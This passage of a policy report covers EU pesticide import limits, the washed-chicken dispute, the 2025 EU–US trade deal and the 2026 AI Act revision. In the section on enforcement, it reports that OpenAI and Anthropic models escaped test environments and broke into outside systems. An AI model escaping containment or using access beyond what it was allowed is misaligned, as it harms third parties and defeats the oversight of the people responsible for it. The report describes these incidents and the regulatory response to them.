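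If foreign growers did not adapt, European consumers and livestock farmers would bear much of the cost. More expensive feed would cut pork production by 5.8% and poultry by 5.4%. European crop farmers would gain, growing 47% more citrus and 29% more soybeans and farming another 1.9 million hectares. If foreign growers did adapt, the losses to European livestock farmers would almost disappear, and the growers would bear more of the burden because their own costs would rise. Exporters who could not adapt would mostly sell elsewhere, often at a discount. The EU would struggle most to replace figs, almonds, hazelnuts and beans.

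The rule does less to achieve its purpose if a grower sells the same lemons to another country, because the grower's workers handle the same pesticide as before. The most expensive scenario, in which no grower gives up the pesticides, therefore also does the least for people and wildlife abroad. The study did not estimate any benefits to health or the environment, so it cannot show whether the rule is worth its cost.

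### Objections under trade law

Marchis estimates that the change could affect about $16 billion of American exports. The United States sold the EU about $13 billion of farm goods in 2024, so the estimate probably includes nearly all of that trade, plus some growth or related products. It covers all sales exposed to the rule, and exporters would lose much less if growers adapted. If those sales fell by 8%, as in the costlier adaptation scenario, the United States would lose about $1.3 billion a year, still 11 times the annual retaliation that WTO arbitrators allowed it over hormones. Many other exporting countries would lose sales too.

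American officials want residue limits to be based on the risk from actual exposure, and they want a full impact assessment before any decision. The Joint Research Centre agrees that its study is not a full impact assessment. The SPS Agreement gives the American position some support. As in the hormone case, the EU would need evidence of risk from the residues themselves, and it would struggle to find any for a pesticide whose residues EFSA considers safe.

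The Commission has therefore prepared an environmental argument. Its staff document says that persistent substances harm ecosystems and migratory species across borders, creating concerns "of a global nature" that are connected to EU territory. The WTO's Appellate Body used similar reasoning in a 1998 case over American rules to protect sea turtles, accepting a link to the United States because the turtles migrate through its waters. The EU had already taken this approach in 2023, when it lowered the limits for clothianidin and thiamethoxam, two insecticides that kill bees, to technical zero from March 2026. Several exporting countries complained in WTO committees that the EU was imposing its own environmental choices on farms with different pests and climates.

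According to a text on EU Monitor, an environmental measure must also be necessary, treat domestic and foreign products even-handedly, and allow for different conditions in exporting countries. The relaxations in the same package could make it harder for the EU to show that it meets these conditions, because Brazil could reasonably ask why its growers must leave no measurable trace of a substance that European growers are allowed to use for three more years.

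### The delay to 2027

National governments agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026. They kept technical zero, but only after an impact assessment, and extended it to pesticides that endanger honeybees or groundwater, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). They also rejected unlimited approvals for most pesticides used in Europe, preferring 15 years for a first approval and 25 for later ones, with some exceptions. Both periods are longer than current law allows.

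The Council hoped for a deal with Parliament by the end of the year, but on 24 November Parliament postponed its vote until 2027 (Boursorama, *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027*, 2026). It did so because members had struggled to agree on a compromise, according to Sandin's *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* (2026). On 23 November, 52 scientific and medical organisations from 16 countries had called for an independent assessment of the health risks. The next day, about a thousand people demonstrated in Strasbourg, according to Mao's *Avec Omnibus X, le futur sera encore pire !* (2026).

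The protesters mainly opposed longer approvals for pesticides in Europe. But the import rule is in the same bill, so the dispute is delaying that rule too. Until legislators agree, the Commission can still lower limits for individual pesticides, as it did for the three fungicides in 2026.

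## Chlorine-washed chicken and the 2025 EU–US trade deal

Since 1997 the EU has kept out nearly all American chicken because American slaughterhouses rinse the carcasses with disinfectants that EU law does not allow. The usual estimates put the lost sales well above those from the hormone ban, yet the WTO has never ruled on the poultry ban. In 2025 the ban came under pressure, along with many other EU rules, when President Trump threatened tariffs on almost everything the EU sells to the United States.

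### The safety argument

In an American poultry plant, a government inspector checks the gutted birds for contamination. The plant then gives them a final wash, and may spray them with an antimicrobial rinse or add one to the cold water that chills them. The rinse reduces bacteria such as Salmonella and Campylobacter, which cause much of the food poisoning in the US and Europe. The practice is popularly known as chlorine washing, although most American plants have since switched from chlorine to peroxyacids.

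In the EU, meat businesses may clean the surface of a carcass only with water, unless the Commission has approved another substance. According to the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service, American poultry exports to the EU stopped in April 1997, when the EU banned chemical rinses for poultry.

The United States asked the EU to approve four poultry rinses in 2002. In 2005 EFSA concluded that they posed no risk to public health if processing plants used them as described, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Poultry Dispute on the Use of Pathogen Reduction Treatments (PRTs)*. In 2008 EFSA considered whether the rinses might encourage bacteria that resist them or antibiotics, and found no published data that settled the question.

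The main European objection is about hygiene rather than residues on the meat. Producers argue that a rinse at the end of the line lets a company neglect hygiene on the farm and during slaughter. They say they have spent a lot of money preventing contamination at every stage, and the European Parliament supported them in a 2008 resolution. EFSA warned in its opinions that rinses cannot replace good hygiene and that peroxyacids may not be very effective, which gives the producers' view a little support. There is also some evidence that chlorine can make tests less reliable. In 2018 microbiologists at the University of Southampton found that it left some Salmonella and Listeria alive on spinach but undetectable by standard methods, though they did not test chicken.

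Still, a plant can both keep its birds clean and rinse them. In 2012 EFSA criticised the EU's own meat inspection for doing too little to detect and control Salmonella and Campylobacter in chicken. Since 2013 the EU has allowed slaughterhouses to wash beef carcasses with lactic acid, which is hard to reconcile with a general objection to rinsing. The evidence supports the American position that washed chicken is safe to eat. The European claim about incentives is plausible but much harder to test.

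### A stalled case and a failed treaty

At a summit in May 2008, the Commission promised Washington that it would propose lifting the ban. Under its proposal, a plant could use only one of the rinses, only on whole carcasses, and would have to rinse the bird with water afterwards and label it. Within weeks, national officials rejected even this limited proposal by 316 votes to none. Britain, which had 29 votes, abstained. Agriculture ministers voted the same way in December. The Commission had been able to approve GM imports because governments were divided over them, but no government voted for washed chicken.

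The Bush administration began a WTO case on 16 January 2009, four days before it left office. The WTO agreed to set up a panel that November, but the two sides never appointed its members, and USTR's *Certain Measures Affecting Poultry Meat and Poultry Meat Products* still lists the case as pending. The United States may have stopped there because it had won the hormone dispute a decade earlier and the EU had kept the hormone ban anyway.

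Some estimates put the lost American sales at $200–300 million a year. That may be too high, since all the fresh, chilled and frozen poultry that the EU imported in 2015 was worth about $370 million. American plants could sell unwashed chicken to Europe, as ranchers do with untreated beef, and the EU would probably accept it, but almost no plants do. Chicken is cheaper than beef, so there is less money to pay for a separate supply, and exporters have had no duty-free quota like the one for beef.

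The ban then became an issue in talks that began in 2013 on a proposed EU–US trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). The American poultry industry said it was unlikely to support a treaty that did not open the European market. In Germany, campaigners made the *Chlorhühnchen*, or chlorinated chicken, a symbol of what TTIP would bring. Chancellor Angela Merkel promised in 2014 to keep it out, although Germany's own risk assessment institute did not consider it a danger to health.

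The talks stopped after Trump's election in 2016. Chicken was only one reason they failed, and probably not the most important. The two sides also disagreed about special courts for foreign investors and access to public contracts. Few voters had an opinion on procurement rules, but chlorinated chicken gave the treaty's opponents an example that everybody understood.

### What the EU conceded in August 2025

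The threat in 2025 was far larger than any the EU had faced over food. In July, Trump said he would impose a 30% tariff on European goods from 1 August. The EU had sold the United States about $600 billion of goods the year before. If trade held steady, raising the tariff on half of that from 15% to 30% would add $45 billion a year in duties. That is almost 400 times the retaliation that WTO arbitrators had allowed over hormones.

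In late July, Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, struck a deal at Turnberry in Scotland under which the United States would charge a 15% tariff on most European goods. The Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, sets out the details but is not legally binding.

The EU gave up little by cutting its industrial tariffs, since these averaged only 1.35% on American goods, according to the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. It also said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by the end of 2028, or about $250 billion a year, more than three times what European buyers spent in 2024. The Commission cannot order companies to buy gas, which means that much of what the EU offered could not be enforced.

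The EU's regulations fared very differently from one another.

| EU rule | What the EU agreed |
|---|---|
| Bans on hormone-treated beef and washed poultry | No change |
| Health certificates for American pork and dairy products | To work on simpler requirements |
| Car standards | An intention to accept American standards, and the reverse |
| Deforestation Regulation | To address American producers' concerns |
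| Carbon border charge | More flexibility, after an exemption for small importers |
| Due diligence law for large companies | To propose changes to its liability and climate rules |
| Network usage fees | Not to introduce them |
| Laws on online platforms and AI | Not mentioned |

Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* reported that the Commission called food safety rules a "clear red line" and said it would not negotiate on them. A shorter certificate changes the paperwork for a shipment of pork but not what the farmer may feed the pigs. The EU also excluded beef and chicken from the better market access it gave other American farm goods, so even unwashed chicken got no better access. That was a commercial choice, and it suggests that the EU again wanted to protect European farmers as well as food safety.

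The concessions on environmental law were more substantial. The Deforestation Regulation requires companies selling goods such as beef, soy and coffee to show that the goods did not come from recently cleared forest. The EU agreed that American production posed a negligible risk of deforestation. The carbon border charge makes importers pay for the emissions from producing goods such as steel, to reduce the leakage that a carbon price inside the EU might cause. The due diligence law makes large companies check their suppliers for labour and environmental abuses.

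The EU did weaken or delay all three laws, but it had begun doing so before the deal. It first postponed the Deforestation Regulation in December 2024, before Trump took office. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt most importers from the carbon charge and to drop the EU-wide liability rules from the due diligence law. European companies had been asking for such relief. In the statement, the EU promised Washington changes that the Commission had already planned.

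The cuts continued in December 2025, when legislators agreed to remove the common liability rules and the duty to adopt climate plans. Zootecnica International's *European Union* reports that they also delayed the Deforestation Regulation again, until 30 December 2026, and simplified it for companies in the EU. The carbon charge took effect in January 2026. Its exemption covers about 90% of the companies that would have had to report, but these are small importers responsible for very little of the emissions. American pressure did not start these cuts, but it may have made some of them deeper and probably made them harder to reverse.

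Network usage fees are payments that telecoms companies wanted from services that send a lot of data, such as Netflix. The EU had no such fee to repeal, but it gave up the option of introducing one, a concession that does not appear in EU law.

### After the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president could not use an emergency powers law to impose tariffs. The same day, Trump ended the tariffs he had based on that law and replaced them with an import surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Japan's trade promotion agency (JETRO 2026). The surcharge can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it.

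The new levy was 10%, lower than the agreed 15%, but the Commission found that it would leave some European exports worse off, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Warns That Trump's New Tariff Policy Breaks Trade Deal* (2026). The agreed 15% included ordinary customs duty, whereas the new levy was added on top of it. On a cheese with an ordinary duty of 10%, importers would now pay 20% instead of 15%.

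In March the administration opened an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in several economies, including the EU. The investigation could let Washington restore tariffs to their earlier level, according to *EU trade deal may face new hurdle* (Shea, 2026). A second investigation dealt with forced labour.

On 31 March the US trade representative published its annual report on foreign trade barriers, which ran to more than 500 pages, over a third longer than the previous one. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026) notes that the report lists the AI Act, REACH, the carbon charge, and EU restrictions on GM food, pesticides and hormones. St. Louis works for Public Citizen, an American consumer group that sees the report as a list of corporate demands. But a rule's inclusion in the report is a poor guide to what happens to it. American officials have complained about the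 hormone ban for decades, and they had already listed the AI Act in 2025.

The EU went ahead with its side of the bargain, although it could have used the court ruling as a reason to abandon it. It had already held up the legislation for its tariff cuts over Trump's threats to Greenland, and the ruling delayed it further (The Straits Times, 2026, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*). Parliament approved the cuts in June by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). The national governments followed unanimously on 25 June, nine days before a deadline after which Trump had threatened higher tariffs (Eighan, 2026, *European Union Implements U.S. Trade Deal*). The ruling had removed one legal basis for tariffs, but others remained, including the national security law behind those on cars and steel.

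Legislators did add safeguards. The cuts expire at the end of 2029 unless the EU extends them, according to Ibec's *EU Parliament and Council Approves Key Tariff Legislation Under EU-US Agreement* (2026). The EU may suspend them earlier if the United States breaks the deal or targets European companies, or if there are strong enough signs that it will do either. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the EU may also suspend them if American tariffs on products made from steel and aluminium stay above 15% after 31 December 2026.

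The EU's concessions secured a lower tariff than Trump had threatened, but US threats continued. Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026) reported that in May the US trade representative's office said Brussels still needed to deal with regulatory barriers, and that the office would check whether the safeguards complied with the Joint Statement. Two days before the temporary surcharge was due to lapse in July, Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) reported that the EU would probably accept its replacement. Gaveas's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026) reported that in late November the Commission was still urging the United States to respect the 15% cap and rejecting the charge of overcapacity.

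### Switzerland and Britain

Switzerland, a much smaller market than the EU, faced a higher tariff. The United States charged it 39% from August 2025 and agreed in November to cut this to 15%. In return, the Swiss offered duty-free access for American meat, fish and chicken, according to Chandrasekhar (2025), *Will Swiss supermarkets be inundated with cheap, hormone-filled beef*. The EU had refused to include beef and chicken in its own deal.

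The volumes were small, however. The poultry quota was 1,500 tonnes a year, or about 170 grams per Swiss resident. The lower duties reduced Swiss farmers' protection from imports but did not change Swiss food rules. Switzerland bans growth hormones on its own farms but has long allowed shops to sell imported beef from treated cattle if they label it, so it had less to give up on hormones than the EU did.

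Britain kept the EU's bans on hormones and poultry rinses when it left the bloc. It was then free to trade them away, and American farm groups hoped it would. In May 2025 the British government gave the United States a duty-free quota of 13,000 tonnes of beef and secured a general tariff of 10%, but it kept the poultry rule and insisted that the beef come from cattle not treated with hormones.

In November 2026 Britain went further and agreed to follow EU food law. The European Commission's draft *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* covers residues, pesticides and GMOs as well as food safety, and requires Britain to apply the same rules as the EU "at all times", apart from listed exceptions. If the EU changes a rule, even to relax it, Britain must do the same but has no vote on the change.

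In exchange, most border checks on food, animals and plants will end on 1 March 2028, according to Financial News' *UK and EU agree food and farming trade deal* (2026). Neither side has ratified the agreement yet. If it takes effect, a future British government that wanted to admit washed chicken would have to break or leave it. According to Fella's *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (2026), the EU could then respond with temporary measures, and a government that left within ten years would have to pay the EU's costs of rebuilding the border checks.

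American officials anticipated this, and complained in their March report that British alignment with the EU would "unnecessarily restrict trade without furthering safety objectives", according to Agri-Pulse (2026). But the EU buys more than half of Britain's food exports, so British food companies had more to gain from easier access to Europe than from a deal with the US. Trade pressure can evidently strengthen a restriction when the larger customer imposes it.

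### Why food rules held and environmental laws gave way

As with the hormone ban, European farmers have little reason to oppose the poultry ban, since lifting it would mainly help their American competitors. Copa-Cogeca, the farm lobby, attacked the 2025 deal as one-sided and warned against any flexibility on food safety. The environmental laws, by contrast, were newer, and European companies faced much of the cost of complying. Many had not yet set up the necessary systems, so they welcomed a delay that saved them money.

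Voting rules had the same effect. The Commission could offer to change the due diligence law because it expected the governments and Parliament to agree. After the votes of 2008, it had no reason to expect them to agree to allow washed chicken.

A less flattering explanation for the EU's firmness is that Washington may not have pushed very hard on food. Even $300 million of extra chicken sales would equal only 0.05% of the value of EU goods exports to the United States, so American negotiators had little reason to risk the whole deal for them. The EU did keep its food bans under a very large threat in 2025, but nobody outside the negotiations knows whether it would have kept them if Trump had made their repeal a condition of the deal.

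### Pressure on digital rules

EU digital law is a harder test, because American officials care about it much more. The Digital Markets Act applies mainly to American online platforms. Few European companies bear its direct costs, so it has faced less opposition within the EU than the due diligence law. If the EU weakens it, foreign pressure is a more likely cause.

The EU made no concession on this law in August 2025. In April 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his government was discussing it with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF, an American think tank that defends the technology industry, wants Washington to prepare a formal trade investigation in case those talks fail. Such talks could lead to lighter enforcement without changing the law.

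The Commission was still willing to enforce it in July, when it fined Google. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day. If that investigation leads to new tariffs, the EU could argue that they target European companies, and could suspend its own tariff cuts under the safeguards. But this would risk the 15% cap, which the EU made the deal to get, and European carmakers and other exporters would have good reason to object.

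## The first revision of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. In July 2026, six days before the rules on most high-risk AI systems would have started to apply, a new law postponed them. That law also relaxed some duties and added a ban, but it barely changed the rules for the most capable AI models.

### What the Act restricts

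Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules for AI when most regulators had relied on ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act sets different rules for different uses of AI and bans a few practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the indiscriminate collection of online photographs for facial recognition databases. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to search for a kidnapping victim.

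High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet safety requirements. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance, and no authority has to approve the system before it goes on sale.

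Lighter duties apply to systems that could mislead people. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure users know when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has generally had to label it.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also assess and reduce these "systemic" risks, which include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. A model is presumed to pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

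The Act mainly governs AI sold or used in the EU. A provider in California or Beijing has to comply if it puts a system on the European market, or if people in the EU use the system's output. But the Act does not limit how capable a model can be, and it generally does not apply to a company that trains and uses a model only outside the EU. It is therefore more like a residue limit on imported food than a ban on growing a crop. The Act also excludes military uses.

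The Act exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. A company developing a program to sort CVs therefore does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until it sells the program. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying the program on actual job applicants.

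Exempting laboratories from rules for finished products makes sense. But an advanced model can do damage before anyone sells it, as two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed.

### From proposal to law

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. On 19 November, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed one for high-risk systems.

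Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). National governments approved it on 29 June. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, the date it carries in the Official Journal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

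### Later deadlines

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
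| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start some months after it confirmed that the necessary technical standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Legislators made those dates fixed. Companies now know when the rules will start, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

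The delay also exempts more systems indefinitely, because the high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before they began to apply unless its design changes significantly. Suppose a company begins selling a program that ranks job applicants in October 2027. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to meet the requirements from its first sale. Now the company can keep selling new copies after December 2027 without ever meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption ends only for systems meant for public authorities, in August 2030.

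AI companies update their products often, so many of these exemptions may be short. But the rule gives a company a reason to put off an improvement that would count as a significant change.

### Lighter duties

The largest exemption is for machinery. The Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to a factory robot whose AI stops it when a worker comes too close. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. If it does this well, manufacturers will have one set of rules to follow and workers will lose little protection.

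For other products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing safety laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the overlapping duties. This could affect medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission is not allowed to lower the overall level of protection, but the size of the exemptions won't be clear until it drafts them.

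The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Software that only makes a lift more efficient or convenient is no longer a safety component unless its failure could endanger someone, while software that detects a person in the doorway still is.

Smaller companies get simpler paperwork, and the EU extended several concessions to "small mid-caps", which have up to about 750 employees. Most companies that break the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now the lower of the two. A company with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €3 million, down from €15 million under the original Act.

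Legislators kept weaker versions of two duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, whereas the Commission wanted governments to encourage this instead. The final law still requires companies to support their employees' learning, but not to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall under a high-risk heading but that the providers consider harmless. Providers must still list these systems in a public database, but with less detail than before.

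Another change makes it easier to look for discrimination. A company may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in any AI system when no other data would do, and must delete the data afterwards. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this.

The amendment kept all eight original bans and every use on the high-risk list. It also kept the core requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight.

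### A new ban and a stronger AI Office

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The main target is "nudifier" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. Such apps had spread quickly, and around the start of 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women.

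The ban also covers general image generators. A provider breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering requests and responding to reports of misuse. A user breaks it only by making the images on purpose. Cartoons and medical images made with consent remain legal. The maximum fine for a company that violates any of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

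The other main addition gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also makes the underlying model, and on AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. Centralizing enforcement avoids a problem with the EU's data protection law, which critics have long accused Ireland, the European base of many American technology companies, of enforcing slowly. But enforcement now depends more on how many people the AI Office has.

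### Why the EU changed the law

The official explanation is that the technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Standards turn these into specific tests and procedures, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in appointing authorities to enforce the rules. According to the amendment, these delays made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected.

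This explanation fits the pattern of delays well. The rules for general-purpose models started on time, and they did not depend on the missing standards because providers could follow a code of practice that was ready in July 2025. However, the Commission could have written temporary specifications itself, which the Act already allowed in such a situation. The lack of standards also does not explain the permanent changes, such as the exemption for machinery.

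Industry pressure and worry about competitiveness explain those changes better. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for a research project, the policy scholar Philip Haynes writes that big technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and that Merz, the German chancellor, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial uses of AI. Germany is Europe's largest maker of machinery, so the machinery exemption fits his complaint closely. The amendment lists competitiveness as a reason for helping companies that must follow several product laws at once.

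But companies did not get everything they lobbied for. Mistral and the other signatories of the 2025 letter also wanted the EU to pause its rules for general-purpose models, and the EU refused.

There is less evidence that American pressure mattered. Washington has listed the AI Act as a trade barrier, and American companies will benefit from the later deadlines. But the rules on general-purpose models affect the leading American developers most directly, and the EU left those almost unchanged. If it had been trying to satisfy Washington, it would probably have started with those rules. As with gene-edited plants, European companies and governments had their own reasons to want lighter rules.

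### How much the amendment weakened the Act

Some civil society organisations described the amendment as a retreat from "hard-won consumer and human rights", according to Haynes. In their view, a right that job applicants cannot use until December 2027 does little for them before then. European laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but an applicant may not know that a program rejected her, or why.

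Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the relief was too small, but she and the civil society critics largely agree on the facts. Most of the requirements are the same, and companies have longer to meet them.

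The amendment is a clear case of erosion because it delays a restriction and adds exemptions. The erosion is modest so far, and the new ban and the AI Office's powers strengthen the Act. The Commission has not turned against AI restrictions in general. In September 2026 its president, von der Leyen, called for slower development of the most advanced models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

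Whether the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 will be better evidence. The EU has already postponed its Deforestation Regulation twice. If the standards for the AI rules are ready by then, a second delay would be hard to blame on them. If they are still missing, companies could repeat the argument that worked in 2026. Legislators also changed these rules before anyone had seen them in operation, much as Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Nobody can yet compare what the rules cost companies with how much they help the people they protect.

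### Powers over model providers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could do little to enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists until it gained its full powers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

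Detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) make these powers quite intrusive. The Commission may ask a provider for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and early evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

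The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

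The AI Office is small for this task. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe article published before the new powers took effect, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The amendment promises the Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. By October, the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and funding of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

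### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

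*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office was asking model providers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

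On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission has not yet fined any provider under the AI Act.

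The research exemption could stop the case, because both incidents happened during tests and some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them for that reason. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiries as a test of how far the law reaches. The exemption excludes real-world testing, but that may not help the Commission, because the exclusion concerns planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its model to attack anyone.

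The Commission has a better argument in the chapter on general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the word "development" would mean little if everything before a model's release were exempt. The companies could reply that the duty begins only once a model is on the market, and then requires the provider to look back at how it built the model.

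Much may depend on whether the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in the EU when the incidents happened. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the Commission could fine a company for selling a model with poor safeguards, but not for letting the same model escape a few weeks earlier.

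## How far the AI Act is copied or avoided

In August 2022, sixteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that companies would follow some of the Act's rules worldwide and that other governments would copy parts of it. ChatGPT came out three months later, and legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models, so the final Act differs considerably from the proposal they studied.

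### The 2022 forecast

The two researchers expected the high-risk rules to have the most effect on companies' behaviour abroad. A company that makes AI for medical scanners sells to hospitals in many countries, and would probably rather keep one set of risk controls and records than two. They expected much the same for machinery, and thought it plausible for software used to hire and manage workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where suppliers tend to serve a single country. They doubted that the bans would spread through the market, since a company that withdraws a product from Europe has no European version to sell elsewhere.

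Much depended on "early forking", which means splitting off a separate version of a system early in its development. If a rule affects the foundations of a system, such as its training data, a company that wants a separate European version has to develop two systems almost from the start. If the rule only requires a notice telling people they are talking to a chatbot, the company can add it at the end, for European users alone.

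Siegmann and Anderljung thought smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU were the most likely to copy the AI Act, and that China was more likely to copy it than the US federal government. Within the United States, they thought the states were the most likely to do so, especially California, which had already borrowed from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies that already follow a strict rule sometimes lobby for it at home, so that their local rivals have to follow it too. But they knew of only one EU regulation that had spread this way, a scheme for environmental management.

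Nobody can yet test the forecast about high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed those rules. The evidence so far comes from foreign laws, general-purpose models and features of consumer products.

### Laws in other countries

Governments with the same worries can write similar rules without copying each other, so a law that mentions risk and transparency is weak evidence of EU influence. The AI Act's more distinctive features are its bans on some practices and its requirement that providers check a high-risk system before they sell it.

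South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. Anda Bologa, writing for the American think tank CEPA, finds that the act borrows the EU's vocabulary but leaves out the bans and most of the checks before launch. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's maximum fine for a large company that breaks its rules on high-risk systems is at least 700 times as high.

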